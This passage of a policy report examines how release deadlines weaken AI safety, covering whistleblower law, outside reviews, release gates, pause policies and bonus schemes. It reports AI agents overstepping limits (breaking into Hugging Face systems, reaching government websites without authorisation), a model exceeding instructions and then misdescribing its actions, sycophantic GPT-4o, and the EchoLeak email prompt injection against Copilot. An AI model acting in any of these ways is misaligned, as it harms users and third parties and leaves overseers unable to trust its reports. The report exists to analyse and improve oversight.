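- A catastrophic risk must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. An engineer with an odd test result can rarely estimate that.
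- The state can fine a company only $10,000 for retaliation. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in that much in about ten minutes, although the employee can also sue for damages.

SB 53 separately requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Most of the definition covers only incidents in which someone was hurt or a catastrophic risk came about, so it leaves out most near misses. Even the Hugging Face break-in might not qualify, because it caused no known deaths or injuries and the damage was probably far below $1 billion. The definition also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to elicit it and demonstrates a materially greater catastrophic risk.

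*A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) calls the laws of California, New York and Illinois the country's three strongest state laws on frontier AI. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect in January 2027. New York's older whistleblower law already protects contractors, as well as people who report dangers to the public even when no law has been broken.

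The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Companies can sign a code of practice to help show that they comply. Signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and up to 15 days to report some other harms.

| | California | New York | European Union |
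|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report incidents | Developers using more than 10^26 operations | Large developers of frontier models | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
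| Record of use | First public summaries due in 2027 | Not yet in force | Power to fine began in August 2026 |

It is too early to judge these laws by their results. California will publish only anonymised annual summaries of incidents, starting in 2027, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*.

The legal timetables are also much slower than a release. The sycophantic version of GPT-4o went from a small trial to full release in a day, while a tester who uses California's anonymous channel may wait a month to hear back.

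### What happened to 30 whistleblowers

Because the AI laws are so new, the best evidence on how whistleblowers fare comes from other industries. For *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) took a random sample from public lists of notable whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and span 15 industries, but none is from AI. One whistleblower, David Lochridge, warned about the safety of the Titan submersible years before it imploded in 2023, killing five people.

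At least 90% of the whistleblowers worked for the organisation they reported, and about 80% of those insiders were executives or mid-level staff. Half first raised the matter internally, but at least 83% eventually reported it outside the organisation. This fits the idea that people often take their concerns outside after managers fail to act.

Organisations retaliated in 57–67% of the cases. Whistleblowing harmed the person's career in 43–57% of cases and helped it in 17–30%. These figures are ranges because some information was missing. For example, retaliation was clear in 17 cases and possible in three more. Between 20% and 30% of the whistleblowers unfairly lost their jobs, and at least four people received death threats.

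Fear of retaliation was present in at least 43% of cases, social pressure in at least 47%, and doubt that anyone would act in at least 40%. The true rates could all be much higher, because the sources often did not cover these factors. An AI company that only promised not to punish people would therefore leave other common deterrents in place.

The sample includes only people who spoke up and got attention, so it can't show what kept their colleagues silent. Famous cases may also involve more retaliation than usual, because retaliation makes a better news story. Only four of the 30 sought anonymity, but whistleblowers who stay anonymous are less likely to become famous.

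The cases also differ from a typical doubt about an AI model. At least 90% of the whistleblowers knew the general scope and nature of the wrongdoing, while a tester may have only a suspicion. At least two-thirds made their first report within a year of discovering the problem. That may be soon enough for a fraud that lasts three years, but an AI company could release several models within a year.

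Beri and Baker recommend an AI whistleblower office that offers protection, anonymity, advice and a share of any fines. The office would need enough staff to read the tips it receives. The US financial regulator's whistleblower programme received about 24,980 tips in the 2024 financial year, and critics put its staff at 30 to 50 people, or about 500 to 830 tips per person. With a similar workload at an AI office, an urgent warning about a launch could easily wait in a queue.

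### A letter with more than a thousand signatures

Employers can single out one whistleblower more easily than they can single out a thousand people who say the same thing together. On July 28, 2026, employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support international work on the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

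*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) contains a copy of the signatory list saved that day, with 1,134 signatures, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The total soon reached 1,224, according to *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (thezvi), which reprints the letter and quotes an estimate, based on LinkedIn staff counts, that about 10% of Anthropic's staff and 3% of OpenAI's had signed.

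Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist both signed the letter, and both companies endorsed it, so the signatories were not rebelling against their employers. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) explains that the signatories wanted the means to slow development if that ever became necessary, but did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

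The letter is still useful evidence about pressure because it comes from people who feel that pressure and some who create it. They wrote that every company faces "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the same problem. However, the letter is mainly about the speed of AI research, not the release of particular models.

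Nearly a quarter of the signatories on the saved list, 267 people, were anonymous. They may have had many reasons, but some employees evidently did not want to put their names even to a statement their own chief executive had signed.

Speaking as a group can also soften a message. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI, complained that the letter was "softpedaling" the danger. The thezvi newsletter's writer agreed that the letter was milder than his own view but thought fewer people would have signed a stronger one. This resembles the softening in project reports, except that the signatories wanted broad agreement rather than a superior's approval.

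The letter's effect on what companies do is hard to measure. In September, Bores and colleagues called on AI companies to negotiate a common pace that outsiders could verify. But their statement cites recent incidents and doesn't mention the letter, so it is weak evidence of the letter's influence.

A letter works best for a concern that many people share and that will still matter next month. An engineer who finds a worrying result on Wednesday can't gather a thousand signatures by Friday, and most potential signatories couldn't see the evidence because it would be confidential.

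### Outside reviews and what staff tell them

In a third-party compliance review, outsiders check whether a company follows its own safety framework. They might read internal reports, interview staff or inspect the monitoring systems. They do not judge whether the framework is good enough. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) notes that finance, aviation and nuclear power already use such reviews, and that Anthropic and G42 have committed to them.

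Nobody has yet measured whether these reviews make AI models safer. Homewood and colleagues instead draw on findings from auditing research that employees tend to perform better when they expect an audit, and may tell auditors about problems they have not shared with senior managers. Such disclosures would help where the chain of command suppresses bad news.

But staff may also censor themselves because they fear punishment, doubt that speaking up will change anything, or worry about breaking a confidentiality agreement. Homewood and colleagues also cite research in which people acted dishonestly as a group when they shared the reward. If a launch would raise the value of everyone's shares, even colleagues who don't fear their manager might keep quiet to protect each other's money.

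Private interviews and anonymous surveys could reduce this problem, although they can't remove the financial incentive. A reviewing firm also has an incentive to be lenient if it wants the company to hire it again next year.

The reviews may also come too late. Suppose a company is reviewed once a year and releases a new model each month. If a breach is equally likely at any time of year, the next review will come six months later on average, after the company has released about six more models. In the least demanding version that Homewood and colleagues describe, the company doesn't delay anything even when reviewers find a breach. In the more demanding versions, it delays certain actions until it complies in key areas.

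*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) recommended a "trust but verify" approach that combined whistleblower protection with independent evaluation. SB 53 later adopted the protection but was weaker on verification, because it requires large developers to describe their approach to using outside assessors but not to hire any.

### Model cards and prompts to complete them

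A model card is a short document that explains what a model is for, how its developers tested it and where it may fail. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the format in 2019, and developers now publish cards for everything from hobby projects to the most capable commercial models. Companies often call the longer versions system cards.

In 2024 Weixin Liang and colleagues published an analysis of 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face. Developers filled in the training section most consistently and the sections on environmental impact, limitations and evaluation least often, although readers would look for uncertainty in the last two. The researchers also added detailed cards to popular models that had poor ones or none, and found a moderate association with more downloads. This may give developers a reason to write better cards, but it does not show that the cards prevented harm.

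Prompts can make the documents more complete. Avinash Bhat and colleagues built DocML, a tool that reminds data scientists about missing parts of a model card while they develop the model. In a 2023 laboratory study, they found that it could improve documentation. Prompts may also help teams notice the unrecognised assumptions that Mothilal and colleagues described, since asking a team which data sources it left out can make its members realise that they had a choice.

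A model card can be complete and still be useless. Someone can fill in the limitations section with "The model may sometimes make mistakes" without describing the mistakes or how often they happen. A person rushing to finish the card before a launch has good reason to write something this vague, but a laboratory study without a real launch can't show how common that would be.

SB 53 lets developers use a model card or system card to meet its reporting requirements. They must publish this information before or when they deploy a new model. This should discourage launches like that of Deep Research, which OpenAI released before its safety report. But developers can still publish the document on launch day, after making the decision it describes. The law requires large developers to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results and the involvement of outside evaluators. It doesn't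 specifically require them to report how long testing lasted or which tests they skipped.

### Investigating failures of AI agents

Model cards mostly describe a system before people use it. To find out why an agent later failed, investigators need a record of what it did. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) divides the possible causes into system factors such as training data, contextual factors such as a malicious web page, and "cognitive errors" such as misunderstanding a request. It recommends keeping records of the agent's inputs, reasoning and actions, the tools it used, and changes to the system.

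Ezell and colleagues apply the framework to EchoLeak, a weakness that researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2025. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that led Copilot to reveal private information. Public information showed that the system's filters had failed, but not whether Copilot had mistaken the instructions for a user's request or had recognised them as malicious and complied anyway. Microsoft's internal logs could help distinguish these explanations, which might call for different fixes.

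The case shows how the framework can guide an investigation, but not that it would prevent future incidents. Ezell and colleagues acknowledge that the framework does not cover every cause and that understanding of how agents fail is still limited.

If a silent failure goes unnoticed for six weeks, the most useful records may already have been deleted. According to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic in 2025 stored customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its rules. Keeping everything for longer would cost more and put users' privacy at greater risk, so Ezell and colleagues suggest longer storage mainly for riskier uses, such as agents that can spend money.

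The framework also omits causes related to deployment pressure, such as release dates, staffing and bonuses. Ezell and colleagues mention an aviation method for finding causes at four levels, including poor supervision and the organisation itself, but their own list of causes focuses on the agent and its surroundings. An investigator who followed their list could find that a reward signal made GPT-4o sycophantic without asking why nobody had tested for sycophancy.

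The NTSB's Uber investigation shows the value of such questions, because it covered staffing and supervision as well as the car's software. An independent AI investigator would need similar freedom, which Wijk and colleagues did not have at OpenAI. In the frameworks Stelling and colleagues assessed, none of the 12 companies promised to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference.

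### Whether all this produces only paper

Critics can reasonably suspect that many of these measures are symbolic compliance. Stelling and colleagues found that frameworks often used phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" for important actions, including pausing development. A compliance reviewer will almost always find that a company kept a promise that vague.

More reporting can make people less candid. Homewood and colleagues point out that a review showing that a company knew about a harm and did not respond could help prove negligence in court. Employees may therefore avoid writing down their most serious doubts, especially if they expect managers to launch anyway.

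Written commitments can make it harder for a company to abandon a promise quietly. Stelling and colleagues found that xAI committed in February 2025 to having outsiders test its safeguards, then dropped the commitment from the August version of its framework without a clear justification. SB 53 now requires large developers to publish a justification within 30 days of any material change to their framework. It also bans materially false statements about whether they are following it, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. These rules give employees something specific to report when a company breaks its commitments, though they don't force it to have a good framework.

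Records also help investigators after a failure. Boisjoly's written warning of July 1985 did not stop Challenger's launch, but it meant Thiokol could not later claim that nobody had foreseen the danger.

Companies could respond more directly to the charge that internal reporting mostly produces paperwork by publishing how many reports led them to delay a release, limit it or add a safeguard. A low number could partly reflect mistaken reports or a company with few problems to fix. But if staff raised hundreds of concerns over several years and none affected a release, the charge would be hard to deny.

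## Changing the schedule: release gates, holds and the power to stop

With better reporting, the people who decide on a release hear about more doubts, but they still have the same deadline, competitors and bonuses. To try to change those conditions, a company can decide in advance what will delay a release, give someone the power to stop it, or deliberately slow down.

### Error budgets

Google popularised the error budget as a way to settle an argument between its developers and the engineers who ran its services. Managers judged developers largely on how fast they shipped features and service engineers on reliability, so developers wanted more releases and service engineers wanted fewer. With an error budget, both groups agree beforehand on how much failure is acceptable, and releases continue only until that amount is used up.

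Suppose a website's target is to work 99.9% of the time over 30 days, which allows 43.2 minutes of failure. Developers can release as often as they like until outages add up to that much. Feature releases then stop, and engineers work on reliability until the site is back within its target. Urgent repairs and security fixes can still go out.

This makes the people who rush a release bear more of the consequences. If a release causes a 30-minute outage in the first week, the developers have 13.2 minutes of allowed downtime left for the rest of the month. Another mistake could then block the features they want to ship next, without anyone having to prove that the next release is dangerous.

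Managers can still grant exceptions, as Lawrence Mulloy did when he repeatedly waived a space shuttle launch constraint he had imposed himself. The evidence for error budgets comes mainly from accounts by companies that use them, not from comparisons with similar companies that don't.

### A budget for wrong answers

A computer can measure downtime by itself, but an AI model can give wrong answers while the system appears to work. To run an error budget for wrong answers, a team has to define what counts as a wrong answer and then have people or software grade a sample of the model's answers.

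The sample also has to be large. An airline that grades 200 of its chatbot's answers a day grades 6,000 in 30 days, and a 99.9% target allows six of those to be wrong. If the chatbot's true error rate is 0.15%, 50% above the limit, the sample will still contain six or fewer errors in about 21% of months, and releases will continue. If the true rate is exactly 0.1%, the sample will contain more than six errors in about 39% of months, and releases will stop. Grading ten times as many answers would almost always catch the worse chatbot, but would take ten times the work.

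A single budget also treats all errors alike. At a million answers a day, a 99.9% target permits 30,000 wrong answers a month. That may be tolerable for answers about opening hours but not about drug doses, so a team would need separate budgets by severity. The budget for the worst failures would be zero, and the team would have to prevent them before release.

Stopping releases is also harder for a model than for a website, whose developers can usually ship a repair without shipping new features. A model update may change many behaviours at once, as the sycophantic GPT-4o update did, so the release that fixes one fault can introduce another. If the team that wants to ship also grades the model's answers, it has a reason to grade generously.

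There seems to be no published example of an AI team that stops feature releases when wrong answers exceed a budget. The closest equivalent is OpenAI's plan, in its technical report on the Hugging Face break-in, to set thresholds for misbehaviour during training. Different levels would require immediate containment, a correction during the run, or a correction before the next run. OpenAI has not published the numbers, and the thresholds apply to training rather than to products in use.

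### Gates set in advance

A release gate applies a similar rule before launch. OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* sets gates for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. Staff run automated tests and compare the results with warning scores they chose beforehand. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of safety leaders, then judges whether the model has reached "High" or "Critical" capability. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical one also needs them during development.

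The group weighs all the evidence, not only the scores, and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision on its recommendations. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a review of the new version, objects that the framework generally does not specify how sure the company must be that its safeguards work, and so "isn't much of a commitment".

The gate did have an effect in August 2026. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical level of hacking ability in Astra, an unreleased model. A model at that level could, for example, find and exploit unknown weaknesses in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the framework had committed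 the company to pausing development at that threshold.

OpenAI acted before it had proof that Astra was dangerous, which put the burden of proof on those who wanted to continue. But the Hugging Face break-in had happened only weeks earlier, and OpenAI told reporters that although its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the break-in, it had made them more urgent. It is therefore hard to tell how much the written gate would have achieved on its own.

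### Doubts that cannot be measured

None of these gates covered flattery, so they would not have stopped the sycophantic GPT-4o update. After withdrawing the update in 2025, OpenAI promised to approve a model's behaviour explicitly at every launch. It could now block a release for hallucination, deception, unreliability or personality problems, based on "proxy measurements or qualitative signals", even if user trials looked good.

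Besides the testers' missed warning, OpenAI cited the number of people asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which made its personality a safety matter. OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its launch process, planned to let volunteers try some models early, and promised to explain the known limitations of small updates as well as large ones.

The promise doesn't specify how serious a doubt must be to block a launch, or who decides. If any tester's unease were enough, there might be very few launches. But if testers have to persuade the same managers who want to ship, the promise changes little beyond committing those managers to listen.

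Two decisions in 2026 suggest that OpenAI now acts on how its models behave. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how staff using a model built for long tasks saw new kinds of failure that the company's pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to build new tests.

The second case was GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI held back that September. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", the Associated Press reported. The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, which OpenAI had to weigh against unauthorised behaviour. IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026) reports that in tests the model could exceed a user's instructions and then describe its actions inaccurately.

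In both cases staff had seen specific failures, so the promise remains publicly untested in the hardest situation, when staff have only a vague doubt and the numbers are good.

The timing of the September hold is some evidence that a schedule does not always determine when a model is released. OpenAI announced the hold the day before its annual developer conference, when a new model would presumably have been useful. But AI executives were due to meet President Trump on the day of the conference, and the industry was under pressure to be more accountable, so holding a model back had benefits for OpenAI that might not have existed a year earlier.

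Outsiders also couldn't tell what threshold the company had applied. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems, supported the hold but said the published information did not show how likely the model was to cause harm. Fazl Barez, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, also welcomed the hold but argued that such choices should not depend solely on a company's voluntary process. He warned that training a model to do better on the tests it had failed may not fix the underlying problem.

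### How rivals can move a gate

A company that stops at its own gate may watch a rival go ahead. OpenAI's framework allows for this. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area, because the danger is already in the world and its safeguards can do less about it. It must first confirm the rival's release rigorously and then meet three conditions:

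- The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- OpenAI must publicly acknowledge it.
- OpenAI's safeguards must remain more protective than the rival's, and it must share information to support that claim.

These conditions prevent OpenAI from quietly matching the least careful company, but they don't set a fixed minimum. If a rival's safeguards rate 4 on some scale, OpenAI could in principle lower its own from 10 to 5, and then to 3 if the rival later drops to 2. The condition on overall risk is meant to prevent this, but a company may find it easy to argue that each small step adds almost no risk.

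Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its promise to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons: its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and some of the safeguards for future models might be impossible for one company to achieve alone.

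It can be hard to tell whether a model has crossed a risk threshold, as Anthropic found with biology. Its models passed most of the quick tests of dangerous knowledge, so the company could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time the trials finished. Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards anyway, but thought such uncertain evidence would not persuade other companies or governments to act.

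In the policy itself, Anthropic gives competition as a reason, arguing that if one developer paused while others went on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It therefore made its remaining promises to delay depend on what its competitors do. These promises cover "highly capable" models, which could automate or greatly speed up the work of top research teams.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
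|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | To delay as needed until it can make a strong safety case, while it believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards | To delay as needed until it matches or exceeds them |
| Strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
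| A close competitor has weak safeguards | No promise to delay |

Anthropic now doesn't have to delay when nobody knows how careful its rivals are, because the policy requires a delay only if there is strong evidence about them. AI companies keep much of that evidence secret. GovAI points out that the old policy also had an escape clause, which let Anthropic relax its safeguards if a rival was about to cross a threshold without equivalent ones. But Anthropic needed a reason to relax them, and uncertainty about rivals was not enough.

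But the old gate gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that it had crossed a threshold, GovAI explains, because crossing one could lead to huge costs or a pause. A gate can move pressure from the launch decision to the measurement, where it is harder to see. GovAI's writers disliked the loss of the pause commitment at first, but concluded that honesty about constraints was better than a promise the company would not keep. They also worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

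In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision at Anthropic, gives the most detailed inside account of how the gates worked. He credits the old policy with making Anthropic's models much harder to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons. That work needed help from busy people across the company, and a shared requirement gave them a reason to provide it. He was less sure that the work deserved so much effort, and he feared that the security requirements had drawn attention away from dull but useful improvements. He was defending a change he had championed, but not all of his account favours his side.

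Karnofsky's account also contains a rare direct reference to time. Some staff had believed that the company's stricter security standard would stop even technically skilled employees with authorised access from stealing a model, which he calls "an unrealistic goal for the amount of time we ended up having". On May 14, 2025, Anthropic amended the policy to exclude sophisticated insiders from the standard, and activated the new safeguards the same month. Its stated reasons were that few employees could steal a model and that other threats mattered more. That may be right, but Anthropic should expect suspicion because it narrowed the requirement just before it had to meet it.

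Deadlines for safety work can also reduce its quality. In 2024 Anthropic relaxed a rule requiring a full assessment every three months, because the rule had led teams to prioritise frequent testing over thorough testing.

Barkett and colleagues proposed comparing the dates of such revisions with safety findings and competitors' moves. Anthropic issued four further versions between April and July 2026, which adds to the revisions available for comparison. A fair comparison would have to identify which changes loosened the policy, since some may tighten or only clarify it.

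### NASA's independent authority after Columbia

How well a gate works depends on who can waive it, and Mulloy had been able to waive his own. After the loss of Columbia in 2003, the accident board recommended that NASA create an independent technical authority to control safety requirements and every waiver. Headquarters would fund the authority directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost.

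NASA gave this role to its chief engineer. It also set up an engineering and safety centre that could run its own tests, so a worried engineer would not have to depend on the shuttle programme for data.

In 2005 the Return to Flight Task Group, an outside panel, judged that NASA had met 12 of the board's 15 conditions for flying again, including a plan for the new authority. The three it had not fully met included stopping debris from coming off the fuel tank. NASA launched Discovery that July, and a large piece of foam broke off the tank. The foam missed the shuttle, but NASA did not launch another for almost a year.

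Seven members of the panel added sharper criticism of how NASA had used the time. NASA had repeatedly set early launch dates and missed them, so people working on the repairs got little of the benefit of a long delay. They told the panel they would have approached the job very differently if they had known at the start that they had two years.

The new authority faced a public test in June 2006, before the next flight. NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, recommended against launching until engineers had redesigned other pieces of foam. The agency's administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them, reasoning that the crew could shelter on the space station if the shuttle was damaged and that waiting would create more schedule pressure later. Both officials accepted the decision, and Discovery returned safely.

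One safe flight is weak evidence that Griffin was right. But he heard the objection clearly, from people who were not responsible for the schedule, and he made the decision openly. The senior officials who approved Challenger's launch had not known about the engineers' objections. In this case, the objectors' independence guaranteed that Griffin would hear the warning, but he could still overrule it.

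A true veto would go further, but someone responsible only for preventing accidents would have little reason to approve any shuttle flight, because every flight was risky.

### Who can stop an experiment at OpenAI

OpenAI's reforms after July 2026 give staff more power to stop an experiment than to stop a launch. Under the new monitoring rules, OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of its system detecting worrying activity. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams at any hour. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can show conclusively within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

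On June 27, responders advised that the evaluation did not have to stop. Under the new rule, someone would have to justify letting it continue. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have paged staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face's systems. The estimate is encouraging, but it is based on an incident whose details OpenAI already knew.

The company is also working on ways to end an evaluation automatically if nobody answers the page, and to stop all work of a particular type at once. This could prevent a repeat of July, when staff took days to find everything that was still running. Its response plan will specify who can pause work, isolate systems and approve a restart. Restart approval matters because the agents attacked Hugging Face only after OpenAI had restarted the tests.

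The 30-minute rule will be hard to keep if most alarms are false. Suppose the monitor sends 50 alerts of the most serious kind a month, and 49 are false. Even if staff dismiss nine out of ten false alarms in time, they will still pause about five harmless experiments every month. Researchers who lose work that way may press for a looser reading of "conclusively". OpenAI could make any loosening visible by publishing the number of alerts that led to a pause and the number that staff dismissed.

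The rule also covers only training, testing and some internal use. For releases, the Safety Advisory Group still makes recommendations and OpenAI's leadership decides, while a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees safety. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer must approve relevant releases, which is closer to a veto. But the officer works for a company that wants to release models, so neither arrangement has the independence that the Columbia board wanted.

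### The dispute over OpenAI's Preparedness team

The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July. Constantin (2026) repeated the report in *OpenAI preparedness team* and later added a denial from a company spokesperson, who said the team still existed, with research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain. The newspaper did not withdraw its story.

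Both sides agree that senior staff within existing teams now handle the separate subjects, but they disagree about whether that amounts to disbanding the team. Nobody appears to have lost a job, so it would be wrong to conclude that OpenAI stopped assessing these risks.

Constantin was concerned that no single team now sees the whole picture. Jain may see it, since the leaders report to her, but the leaders of two subjects could both miss a danger that combines them. In the weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, different groups at OpenAI had each seen part of the problem. However, Jain's organisation held back GPT-6.1 Astra about two months after the reported change, so at least one costly hold was still possible under the new structure.

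### What a delay achieves

OpenAI paused different kinds of work in 2026. After the break-in, it suspended research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with access to the internet, then let the runs resume one by one. In August it disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned run remained on hold while staff ran smaller ones to study the model's behaviour. In September it again paused training of its most advanced models, after disclosing that agents had exceeded their instructions, including by accessing government websites without authorisation.

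Anthropic changed its schedule without a new incident prompting it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment, while smaller-scale research continued. Anthropic also paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

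In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5–7% of the six weeks. A small effect is plausible because other companies keep working and Anthropic's own researchers can make progress during the delay. The estimate comes from a model of future progress rather than a measurement, but it is a useful caution against assuming that a six-week delay at one company postpones dangerous capabilities worldwide by six weeks.

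The same delay could do much more for the company's own safety work. Six weeks is 30 working days, three times as long as METR had with Claude Mythos 5.1. Engineers could use the time to build logs, write a missing test or repair a weakness in an isolated test environment, whether or not rivals slow down.

Whether testers get the extra time depends on what happens to the release date. If Anthropic starts training six weeks late but keeps the original launch date, testers could have less time than before. A delay between the end of training and the launch protects testing more directly, because testers then have a finished model to test.

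The 14-day wait comes at that point, although it applies to research rather than release. It gives staff time to study a model before colleagues depend on it, which could help companies avoid using models internally before monitoring them properly. But staff won't find everything in two weeks. One of GPT-4's testers said that some of the model's dangerous capabilities had emerged only after two months.

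A company can also end a delay on a set date or when it meets a condition. A date lets people plan, but it can arrive before the work is finished. OpenAI chose a condition in September, when it said training would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". This allows time to finish the work, but the company has to judge its own confidence while its losses from waiting grow. Publishing a list of the required safeguards beforehand would make the condition harder to relax.

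No public data show how many extra tests or repairs resulted from these pauses, or whether teams found faults they would otherwise have missed. It is reasonable to expect that the pauses helped testing, but this has not been shown.

### Bonuses and promotions

Changing the rewards employees get for shipping would address deployment pressure more directly than any pause. No published study seems to have examined whether new bonus or promotion rules have improved safety work at an AI company.

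In 2024, after serious security failures, Microsoft tied part of its senior leaders' pay to security goals and made security part of every employee's performance review. The same year, Boeing gave safety and quality more weight in bonuses at its airliner division. Both companies changed many other things at the same time, so even a clear improvement would not show what effect the pay changes had.

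A badly chosen measure can also reward the wrong thing. In 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon oil rig killed 11 people. Transocean, which owned the rig, still paid its executives part of their safety bonus for that year because its overall rate of recorded incidents had been low. The company called 2010 its best year ever for safety. It later apologised for the wording, and the executives gave the money to a fund for the victims' families.

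An AI company that paid bonuses for low incident counts could make the same mistake, and would give staff a reason not to report incidents. It would do better to reward work that people can check, such as having monitors running before launch or completing the repairs agreed after a failure. Promotion committees could give an engineer who finds a serious fault as much credit as one who ships a feature.

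Employees' shares in the company may weaken any such reform. If an engineer owns $1 million of company stock and a successful launch raises its price by 5%, the engineer gains $50,000, whatever the bonus scheme rewards. A serious accident could cost far more, but it may never happen, whereas the gain from launching may come within days.
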